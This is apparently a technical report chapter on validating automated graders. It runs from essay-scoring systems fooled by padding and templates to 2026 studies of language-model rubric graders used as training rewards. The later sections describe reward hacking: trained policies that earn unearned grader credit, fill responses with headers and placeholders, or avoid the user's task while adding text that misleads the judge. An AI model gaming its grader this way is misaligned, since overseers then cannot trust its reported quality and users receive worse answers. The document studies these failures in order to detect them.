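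$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

The fraction in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) divides the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay by the average squared difference between randomly paired scores. With only two possible scores, QWK is the same as Cohen's kappa.

Here are six essays on a scale from 1 to 6, scored by a person and by two invented machines:

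| Scorer | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Essay 6 | QWK with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Machine A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Machine B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.22 |

Both machines match the human on four of the six essays. Machine A is one point off on the other two, so its average squared difference is 2/6, or 0.33. Random matching would give 4.5, and 1 − 0.33/4.5 is 0.93. Machine B is three points off on the same two essays, so its average squared difference is 3, compared with 3.83 for random matching.

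The best-known acceptance standards come from three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*:

- QWK or correlation between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Machine-human agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

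Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the reasoning behind 0.70: its square is 0.49, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of threshold "rather arbitrary". They illustrate the permitted drop with an example in which two humans agree at 0.80 but the machine agrees with humans at only 0.60, so it fails because the drop of 0.20 is too large. The limit on average scores catches a machine that is generally too strict or too lenient. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the machine's average may differ from the human average by up to 0.15 points.

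A machine can do much better than these standards require. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test item that asked students to write about a picture. Two human ratings correlated at 0.82, while the machine's scores correlated at 0.99 with the students' "true" scores, the average that many raters would give. Multiplying 0.99 by the square root of 0.82 gives the machine's correlation with a single rater, about 0.90. The machine therefore agreed with a human rater better than a second human did, so human agreement was again not an upper limit. Uto (2026) uses the same theory of rater error in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* to calculate the highest QWK attainable on a given dataset.

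None of the three numerical limits covers essays written to fool the machine, but Williamson and colleagues set the limits within a broader framework that includes checking how scores relate to independent measures and how they affect different groups. They intended the guidelines for machines that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), also at ETS, treat agreement as one part of the case for a scorer and consider it critical to check how its scores relate to other measures of writing ability as well.

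An automated scorer with a serious weakness can easily pass validation on ordinary essays. Suppose human and machine scores both average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and QWK is 0.80. If one essay in a thousand then uses a trick that earns a 6 from the machine but would earn a 1 from a person, QWK falls only to 0.79. If one essay in ten uses it, QWK falls to 0.10, even though the scoring program hasn't changed.

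### Stumping e-rater

ETS looked for such tricks early on. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited writing specialists, linguists, language-testing experts and software experts. According to a summary by the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), they encouraged them to write essays that would trick e-rater into scoring them too high or too low. Human readers and e-rater then scored the essays.

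Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. Repetition was evidently one of the tricks that worked. In a later chapter on the study, Powers and colleagues (2014) report that ETS responded by adding flags to e-rater for essays with this kind of repetition. Flagged essays go directly to human raters and get no e-rater score.

Asking for both scores that were too high and scores that were too low made sense for an exam, because a student who writes an unusual but excellent essay deserves a fair score. When the score is used as a reward, undeserved credit is more worrying than an undeserved low score.

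A flag for repetition also catches only one trick. It leaves the weights that rewarded repetition unchanged, so other kinds of padding could still raise the score.

### BABEL and the safeguards at ETS

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman describes a program he developed to generate nonsensical essays. He wanted to demonstrate that a student could get a high score from any of several scoring programs by adding the right proxies for good writing to any paper, however incoherent. His program is stronger evidence of a flaw than a few clever essays by experts, because it has no writing skill.

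In 2018, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported a new advisory for e-rater that could flag BABEL essays. This addresses the narrow threat of a student memorizing the generator's output, but it is a weaker answer to Perelman's main point. A student could use the same sort of vocabulary and phrasing in an otherwise poor essay that doesn't resemble BABEL's output, and the advisory might well miss it.

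ETS had a more general safeguard on the GRE, a "check score" arrangement that compared e-rater's score with a human one (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE*). A human rater will give a page of gibberish a low score, so a high score from e-rater would stand out. Unlike a flag for repetition or BABEL, this comparison can reveal tricks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they don't also fool the human rater.

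Having a human score every essay is expensive, and the machine then replaces only the second reader. According to ETS, more than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays.

*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) cites reports that public schools in Ohio used automatic scoring without human intervention. It also cites other reports that students in Utah scored lower when they used keywords relevant to the question and higher when they included unrelated content.

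### Later tests of neural scorers

By 2020 many researchers had replaced hand-chosen features with neural networks that learned to predict human scores directly from the text. Agreement with human raters rose, but the new scorers were still easy to fool.

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested four neural scorers and one feature-based scorer on a public dataset of about 13,000 high-school essays on eight prompts. The edits, which altered essays by up to 25% of their length, added song lyrics, unrelated lines from Wikipedia or plainly false statements, repeated or deleted sentences, or introduced bad grammar. On a ten-point scale, human raters lowered their scores by three to four points on average. The automated scorers lowered theirs by at most two points on some tests and raised them by one point on others.

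Part of that contrast may exist because the human raters knew the original essay's score when they scored the altered version, which probably encouraged them to mark it down. But this can't explain why unrelated content raised the machines' scores on average.

Kabra and colleagues call a scorer overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its score. In the terms used earlier for rubric graders, an overstable scorer fails sensitivity tests. An oversensitive scorer fails invariance tests, because its score changes a lot after a trivial edit. It might seem that a scorer can't have both faults, but Singla and colleagues found both in the same three neural scorers:

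| Scorer | Average QWK with human raters |
|---|---|
| MANN | 0.78 |
| SkipFlow | 0.764 |
| Based on BERT, an earlier language model | 0.74 |

All three exceed the 0.70 standard. Singla and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words, to find the words that contributed least. They could delete the least important 40% of an essay's words and change MANN's score by less than 1%, even though the remaining text was often ungrammatical. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could shift the score by half the scale. These trigger words tended to occur in training essays with a particular score, so the scorer had learned to associate them with that score.

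Adding trigger words is closer to reward hacking than deleting text is. A trigger word raises an essay's score without improving the essay. Deleting 40% of an essay without changing its score shows how little of the text affects the score, but the student gains nothing from it. Singla and colleagues found both kinds of edit using information from inside the models, which test-takers don't have, so their results measure how fragile the scorers are, not how often students could exploit them.

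Some tricks also fail to carry over from one scorer to another. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) found that adding false statements such as "the world is flat" raised scores from SkipFlow and MANN. Rare words such as "legerdemain" lowered scores, although critics of earlier scorers had complained that obscure vocabulary earned extra credit. A tester who tried only the tricks known from older programs would have missed the weakness for false statements.

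Singla and colleagues proposed training separate models to detect suspicious essays and sending those essays to human raters. Their detectors were more than 90% accurate in most tests, but the tests used a fixed set of altered essays and so don't show how well a detector works once people start writing to avoid it.

### Test-takers who adapt to the detector

Pearson, which runs the Pearson Test of English, has seen this happen. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes test-takers who memorize a template, a polished essay with gaps for a few words about the topic. These templates, which include advanced vocabulary, varied sentences and connecting phrases, spread online because memorizing a whole essay for every possible question would be too much work.

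Samant and colleagues built a detector that measures how much of a response matches neither a known template nor the wording of the question. They trained it on 213 responses and tested it on another 106. It flagged 32 of the 55 heavily templated responses (58.2% recall) and none of the other 51, though with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. They chose a cautious threshold because wrongly flagging an honest test-taker could harm that person.

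After Pearson released the first detector, the share of responses it flagged declined steadily. Samant and colleagues looked at recent responses and social media and found that test-takers had switched to new templates. Forum users wrote that the "algorithm had changed". Each updated detector caused a jump in the detection rate, followed by another decline. The published chart omits percentages and dates, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

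The detector did improve the advice that people gave online. They increasingly told test-takers that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that they had to write about the topic in correct English. Blocking an easy trick can therefore lead people to do the work the test is meant to reward, if that work is the next easiest way to a high score.

Human labels were also a weak point. In a separate set of 4,000 responses, two readings agreed on whether a response used a template 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.446. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt at first and recognize it only after several near-identical responses. The same could easily happen to physicians checking a grader. A physician may find "correct the acidosis cautiously" reasonable in one response, and realize it is a stock phrase only after seeing it in many.

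### Test-takers and policies

Automated essay scorers agreed with human raters on essays by people who were mostly trying to write well. That agreement was little help in predicting how the scorers would perform once people changed their writing to raise their scores. A rubric grader validated on ordinary responses could have the same problem when used as a reward, although policies differ from test-takers in ways that increase the risk in some respects and reduce it in others.

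A policy gets far more tries and feedback than a test-taker. The GRE had two essays per sitting in 2012, so someone who took it three times wrote six essays, and never learned which sentence had helped. A policy gets a score for every response it writes. With sixteen responses to each of the roughly 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues released, one pass produces about 320,000 scores. If a trick turns up by chance in one response in 10,000, the chance of it appearing in the six essays is less than one in a thousand, but it would appear about 32 times in the training pass.

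Test-takers partly make up for this by pooling what they learn. The templates came from forums, influencers and test-preparation companies, which could draw on many people's experience. The people who wrote them had only rumor and occasional scores to go on, but they adapted to each new detector. A policy can learn a trick without anyone having to notice it or pass it on.

The tricks themselves are less likely to carry over. A language model that checks an essay against specific criteria would probably reject gibberish or song lyrics. Prompt-specific rubrics are also harder to satisfy with a template than e-rater's single model for all prompts, since a template can't supply the 150 mEq dose in one case and the right scan in another. General criteria, such as whether a response seeks missing context, are easier to satisfy with stock phrases.

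ETS's most general safeguard, a human score for every response, would be hard to copy. Lawyers in the study by Yang, Chen and colleagues took 4.7 minutes to score a response, and at that rate, scoring all 320,000 responses once would take about 25,000 hours.

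## What training runs show about validated graders

Several 2026 studies tracked language-model graders during training. In each, a second judge periodically scored the policy's responses, so the researchers could check whether responses improved, by that judge's assessment, as the reward rose.

### Two graders in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues used two graders, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in medicine and science, with one run for each grader in each subject. The medical runs used 12,519 training prompts and the science runs 19,806, with identical training settings. After every 25 training steps, the checkpoint answered 300 held-out prompts in its subject, and both the training grader and the panel of three frontier models graded those answers.

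The exploitation rate measures how much of the newly earned credit the panel rejects. Let *N*ₜ be the set of criteria, across all prompts, that the training grader credits at checkpoint *t* but didn't at the previous one. For each criterion *c* in that set, *w* is its weight, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it at *t* and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Exploitation rate at } t = \frac{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c\,J_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

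Suppose one checkpoint answers the bicarbonate question with only the formula. The next checkpoint also gets credit for the dose (5 points) and for explaining why the first correction is partial (4 points). The panel accepts the dose, but all three models reject the explanation because the response only advises correcting the acidosis cautiously. Four of the nine new points are unearned, so the exploitation rate is 44%. If one panel model had accepted the explanation, the rate would be 0.

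With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 100 new criteria between every pair of checkpoints, while correct new credits fall from 156 to 54 because the policy has already learned to meet the easy criteria. The wrong share then rises from 39% to 65%.

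In the real runs, wrong credits did increase, but progress also slowed. With GPT-4o-mini as the weaker grader, the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and then stayed around 0.35. Training with the weaker grader therefore improved the policy, but nearly all the improvement came in the first half.

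Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying rubrics the policy hadn't trained on:

| Training step | HealthBench score, trained with GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench score, trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

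After 50 steps, the runs graded by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B are indistinguishable, so a short trial wouldn't have shown which grader made the better reward. The GPT-4o-mini run peaks at step 200 and then declines. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain over the untrained policy, but their published scores give about 19%. The final policy still had about 62% of the gain that GPT-OSS-120B produced.

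The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to small policies. However, the larger policies earned more reward from the panel. For the largest, that reward was highest at the final checkpoint, step 400, so a policy can evidently keep improving while its exploitation rate rises.

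### When a stronger judge's score peaks and falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a clearer decline in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, using rubrics from RubricHub, the public collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded the policy's responses to the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every training response.

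Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science test of 368 research questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The same thing happened with smaller policies. The table gives Claude's score at its peak and its average over steps 400 to 600:

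| Policy | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Each peak is the best of about 30 noisy evaluations, so it is partly luck, and the true decline in medicine may be smaller than the table suggests. The declines in science are much too large for luck to explain. The average reward on the training prompts was between 93% and 98% in all six runs, so monitoring it would not have revealed the declines.

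### Could the stronger judge be at fault?

Claude can make mistakes too, so a fall in its score isn't automatically a fall in quality. But a constant bias can't explain the two curves. Let *q* be the true quality of the policy's responses at checkpoint *t*. Suppose the training grader always scores *a* points too high and the stronger judge always scores *b* points too low:

$$\text{training score}_t = q_t + a \qquad\qquad \text{stronger judge's score}_t = q_t - b$$

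Between any two checkpoints, both scores change by exactly the change in *q*, so one can't rise while the other falls. Constant error rates can't make them move in opposite directions either, if the rates are the same for every criterion and the grader's gain is positive. The average score then equals the false-positive rate plus the gain times the share of criteria truly met, so it rises and falls with quality.

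The argument fails if the bias depends on what the policy writes. If *a* grows because the policy adopts habits that earn undeserved credit, that is exploitation. But *b* could also grow. Suppose quality improves by 5 points while the share of long, heavily formatted responses rises from 10% to 90%, and Claude scores such responses 10 points too low. Claude's average score then changes by 5 − 8 = −3 points, about the decline in the medical run, even though the responses have improved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out.

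The training grader's scores can also rise while another judge's fall, even with fixed error rates, if those rates differ between criteria. Suppose the training grader scores structure accurately but rarely detects missing content. If the policy's outputs become better structured but leave out more content, their scores will rise with that grader and fall with a judge that is accurate on both criteria, and the fall will reflect a real decline in quality.

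The responses suggest that the policy was exploiting the grader. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and in science every response reached the length limit. These are unlikely to be improvements that Claude underrated. The evidence is weaker in medicine, where the decline is only a few points and a growing bias in Claude could explain more of it.

### Equal agreement, different results

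Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested most directly whether agreement predicts what happens in training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and had it score responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained small Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the reference's reasoning.

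Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the reference on 738 examples, then used the judge's scores as rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The reference scored the resulting policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Training judge | Agreement before training (Krippendorff's alpha) | Reference's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rise, then fall sharply |
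| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, imitates short reasoning | 0.799 | Suffer most among the reasoning lengths tested |
| 8B, imitates medium reasoning | 0.860 | Hold up better, but stay below those with full reasoning |
| 4B, imitates full reasoning | 0.859 | Keep rising |
| 8B, imitates full reasoning | 0.893 | Keep rising |

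Agreement was a poor way to compare judges of different kinds. Three of these judges have an agreement of about 0.86, yet the reference's scores fell in one case, held up moderately in another and kept rising in the third. The judge with the highest agreement, 0.897, led to a decline, but the 4B judge, at 0.859, did not. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak.

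The policies that seemed to succeed had also failed. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of them and found that it consistently avoided the user's task and added text that misled the judge into approving. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 also chose this policy's responses over those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time.

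A grader that imitates the reference's reasoning may also share its weaknesses. This could explain why policies trained with such graders learned to fool the reference as well. If so, high agreement between the training grader and the reference would make the reference less useful as a check.

Most of these judges gave a single score instead of a verdict on each criterion, so the experiment isn't a direct test of rubric graders. Only one version used rubrics, and it failed like the other versions that didn't reason. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch among reward models that use rubrics to compare two responses. GRPO training with the reward model that best predicted people's preferences produced a policy that claimed to have followed its instructions but did worse than the original policy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions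 that a program can check.

### Planting a known bias

An ordinary grader has many flaws, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang and colleagues avoided this by planting a single known flaw in the reward for each run. The reward was a rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B, plus 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen habit. The habits were using particular words, adding blessing phrases, praising one's own answer and following a particular structure. For each habit, they trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset that tests whether a model follows instructions.

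The table covers the six runs in which the policy learned to exploit the bonus. The onset is the step at which the extra reward and the habit had both become common enough to pass a set of thresholds. The final score is from HealthBench for the HealthBench runs and from IFBench, another test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs.

| Dataset and rewarded habit | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Final score |
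|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Every run had the same bonus and the same model judging the rubric, so checking that model's verdicts on criteria before training would have given the same agreement figure for every run on a given dataset. Yet the onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

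Wang and colleagues explain the timing with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the habit among responses that did the task well with its odds among the rest. A ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in bad responses, so learning to do the task well works against it. The habit began later in runs with lower odds ratios (rank correlation about −0.83), although six runs are very few for such a claim. The pattern also held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

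A flaw that appeared late in training was no less harmful. Training without any bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Self-praise appeared late, and the bonus for it lowered the score to 36.1, while the two habits that appeared early left it slightly above 42.8. If the self-praise run had stopped at step 400, the problem would have gone unnoticed.

A bonus of 0.5 is much larger than most natural grading errors, so the speed and damage in these runs may not be typical. But the runs show that the same rubric judge can fail early, late or not at all, depending on which habit the reward favors.

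### Did agreement before training predict the failures?

The four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues allow the closest comparison for rubric graders. The first two columns of figures come from tests on ordinary responses, and the last from training:

| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel | Macro-F1 against experts | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 0.802 | 15–21%, no trend |
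| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 0.801 | 19–28%, no trend |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 0.763 | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 0.745 | Rises from 63% to 75% |

In both subjects, the grader with the higher agreement, whether measured against the panel or the experts, was also the better one for training.

The graders' agreement scores in medicine did not indicate how large the failure would be. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 and the other grader 0.802, yet the exploitation rate climbed by 26 points with GPT-4o-mini and not at all with the other. GPT-4o-mini's score would even look reassuring beside the 0.57 to 0.73 that HealthBench physicians score against each other, although those figures come from different rubrics. The exploitation rate also climbed more in medicine than in science, even though GPT-4o-mini agreed better with both the panel and the experts in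 medicine.

A more useful figure from the same test is the share of a grader's credits that are unearned. If the panel marked about 30% of criteria as met before training, GPT-4o-mini credited about 33.5% of the medical criteria, including 10.3 percentage points that were unearned, so 31% of its credits were wrong. The same calculation gives 44% for GPT-4o-mini in science, and 15% and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and science. These shares put all four runs in the right order and roughly match the first exploitation rates, but they don't predict which rates will rise.

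Yang and colleagues show that agreement between graders can fall very low. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the medical criteria and Claude credited 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini alone credited 41.5% of the criteria and Claude alone credited 2.5%, so they agreed on the other 56%, with a kappa of about 0.14. In science, they also agreed on about 56%, with a kappa of 0.18.

The fall from 83% and 76% is partly due to differences in the policy, rubrics and reference, not only to training. When the gap between the two scores in the medical run was still 29 points, the judges could have agreed on at most about 71% of criteria. The gap later grew to 44 points, and that growth is a better guide to training's effect.

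The same grader, here GPT-4o-mini, can also lead to quite different results. Yang and colleagues tested a method that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half the criteria left out, Claude's average for the 8B science policy late in training was 57.4%, compared to 50.4% with the full rubric. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with any expert was the same in both runs, so it couldn't have predicted the difference.

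Results also vary by chance between runs. In the one setting where Yang and colleagues repeated a run with this method, the late averages were 23.1% and 26.2%. That difference is about as large as the 8B policy's entire medical decline. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we don't know how much their exploitation rates would vary between identical runs.

Two graders in two subjects are too few to establish a general relationship between agreement and failure. If agreement didn't affect training, the grader with higher agreement would still do better in one subject half the time, and in both at least a quarter of the time. With only two points per subject, we also can't tell whether a grader with 88% agreement would behave more like GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, or whether there is a threshold at all.

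The two graders also differ in more than accuracy, because GPT-OSS-120B reasons before giving its verdicts and GPT-4o-mini doesn't. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this could matter even between graders with equal agreement. A fair test of agreement as a predictor would need many graders, including several with similar agreement but different designs, and repeated training runs with each.

### The reference graders are models too

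The main weakness of this evidence is that language models decided when the training grader was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts only on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but the exploitation rate depends on the trained policies' responses. Those responses also became unlike the policy's earlier ones, growing to about four times their original length in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini.

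Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because they count only the panel's unanimous rejections. That holds only if those rejections are almost always right, which a macro-F1 of about 0.80 against experts leaves in considerable doubt. If experts overturned a fifth of the rejections, the rise from 39% to 65% would become 31% to 52%, not counting any wrong credits the panel missed. The rates would probably still rise, but their exact values are uncertain.

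The other studies have less human evidence about quality. Yang and colleagues relied on Claude without comparing its judgments with those of experts. In the planted-bias study, five of the researchers labeled 120 responses and mostly agreed, but they judged whether the habit was present, not whether the response was good.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the reference grader was wrong about the policies that appeared best, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the responses. The reference was GPT-OSS-120B, the same grader that performed well for Mahmoud and colleagues. Its scores for the misjudged policies rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted about 475 steps. Steps aren't directly comparable between the two setups, but a flat exploitation rate over that length is weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120B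 would remain reliable in a longer run.

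## Checking the grader again on outputs from training checkpoints

A physician's check of the grader on ordinary responses can go out of date as the policy changes, and a stronger model used to check the grader may make the same mistakes. Experts therefore need to label some of the responses the policy writes during training. They need to label only a small fraction if the sample concentrates on verdicts that training has just changed.

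### Setting up the check

The developer has to plan the check before training starts, because it relies on saved responses and on a comparison with the untrained policy.

1. Set aside a fixed list of prompts that the policy won't train on. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same 300 in each subject throughout. With new prompts each time, a harder batch could look like a worse grader.
2. Choose the checkpoints in advance, at equal intervals. At each one, save a response to every prompt, along with the training grader's verdicts.
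3. Draw about half of the sample from criteria that the grader has newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Draw the rest at random from all the other criteria, including those the grader rejects. If the sample held only credited criteria, the experts could guess every verdict.
4. Mix in responses from the starting policy as controls.
5. Show the experts the prompt, the response and the criterion, but not the checkpoint or the grader's verdict.
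6. For each checkpoint, calculate how often the experts reject what the grader credited, and compare the rates over time and with the controls.

Other fields already use parts of this design. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a 2026 study of harmful behavior learned in training, three of its authors scored 50 responses from each of three environments without seeing which model or training step had produced each response or how the judge had scored it. Responses from the last third of training were three times as likely to be sampled, so if every stage produced equally many, about 30 of each 50 came from that third.

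In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared image generators by having the same person label both images for a prompt, so that a strict or generous labeler would affect both alike. Likewise, the same physician should label all the responses to a given prompt, whatever checkpoint they come from. Hiding which checkpoint produced each response won't work perfectly, because responses can grow to several times their original length during training and experts may notice.

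If the experts label in several rounds, each round should include some of the same control responses. If their verdicts on those responses change, the experts have become stricter or more lenient.

### What the controls are for

Newly credited criteria have a high error rate even when the policy isn't exploiting the grader. Suppose a grader gets 5% of verdicts wrong at random, so it has no flaw that the policy could learn to exploit. Suppose also that, out of 1,000 criteria, the old and new responses both meet 280, neither meets 700, and only the new response meets 20. On average, the grader will newly credit about 33 criteria that the new response doesn't meet and 31 that it does, so just over half of the new credits will be wrong.

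This happens because a criterion is selected for the set when its verdict changes, and random errors often change verdicts. Such errors may account for some of the 39% exploitation rate at the start of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason to pay more attention to the later rise than to the starting level.

The developer can measure this background rate by sampling two responses to each prompt from the starting policy. Criteria that the grader credits in the second response but not the first are the right controls for newly credited criteria, because no training took place between the two responses.

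### Why a random sample can miss the problem

Suppose 300 prompts have ten criteria each, the grader newly credits 150 of the 3,000 criteria at every checkpoint, and the share of these new credits that are wrong rises from 40% to 65% over training. An expert who labels 200 random criteria at each checkpoint will see about ten new credits, of which about four will be wrong early on and six or seven later. The rise adds only 1.25 percentage points to the grader's overall error rate, which is within the margin of error for 200 labels (about ±4 points if the overall rate is near 10%).

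A random sample will eventually find the problem if the wrong credits keep accumulating. By the end of the 8B medical run by Yang and colleagues, the training grader alone credited about 41% of all criteria. Even 50 random labels would have revealed this, but Claude's score had peaked about 360 steps earlier.

Oversampling makes the sample's raw error rate a biased estimate of the grader's overall error rate. Suppose 40% of the 150 new credits are wrong, along with 8% of the other 2,850 verdicts. The overall error rate is 9.6%, but a sample of 100 verdicts from each group would show 24%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all 3,000 verdicts corrects this.

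In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which builds rubrics for research reports, the first author labeled 300 items without seeing the model labels and agreed with one judge on 223 of them, or 74.3%. Weighting the sampled groups by their real proportions raised agreement to 81.3%, a correction of 7 percentage points.

A sample chosen for difficulty or disagreement can't be used to estimate a grader's overall accuracy. For *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, people labeled 31 runs chosen mainly because they were difficult or the two model judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases. The paper treats this result as an audit of disagreements, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. A developer who sends experts only the criteria on which two graders disagree should treat the results the same way.

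### How many labels the check needs

Suppose experts label 200 newly credited criteria from one checkpoint and reject 30% of them. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.064$$

or about ±6 percentage points. This assumes independent labels. If the criteria come from 100 prompts, two from each, and errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows to ±7 points. With ten criteria from each of 20 prompts, it is almost ±11, so it pays to spread the labels over many prompts.

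Detecting a change is harder than measuring one rate, because both checkpoints contribute error. The table shows how many newly credited criteria experts must label at each of two checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% significance level:

| Share of new credits that experts reject | Labels per checkpoint, independent | Labels per checkpoint, two per prompt |
|---|---|---|
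| Rises from 30% to 40% | 350 | 420 |
| Rises from 30% to 50% | 90 | 110 |
| Rises from 30% to 60% | 40 | 50 |

Detecting a rise as large as the 26 points in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run would therefore take only about 55 independent labels per checkpoint, if experts agreed with the panel. Peng and colleagues spent about 12 minutes per item on double labeling and review. At that rate, 55 labels take 11 hours and 350 take 70 hours. A few hundred labels can reveal serious exploitation, but they can't show that a grader's accuracy has stayed the same to within a few points.

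### What studies with human labels have found

The closest published example is *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, in which Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with rubrics that reward or penalize separate steps of a solution. To check the training grader, GPT-OSS-20B, they took ten solutions from each of ten checkpoints between training steps 20 and 200. Two of the authors labeled the 664 criteria for these 100 solutions. The grader agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of criteria (kappa 0.76).

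This is more relevant evidence than a check on another model's outputs, because the grader and the responses both come from training. But the annotators were authors with a stake in the method, and the published figure pools all ten checkpoints. The average would be 89.3% whether agreement stayed constant or fell steadily from 96.0% at step 20 to 82.6% at step 200.

Each checkpoint contributes about 66 criteria, so a separate figure for each would have a margin of at least ±7 points. Comparing the first five checkpoints with the last five would be more informative. The steady fall would appear as a drop from about 93% to 86%, with a margin of roughly ±5 points before accounting for clustering. Because the sample wasn't weighted towards newly credited criteria, even a flat trend would be weak evidence against exploitation.

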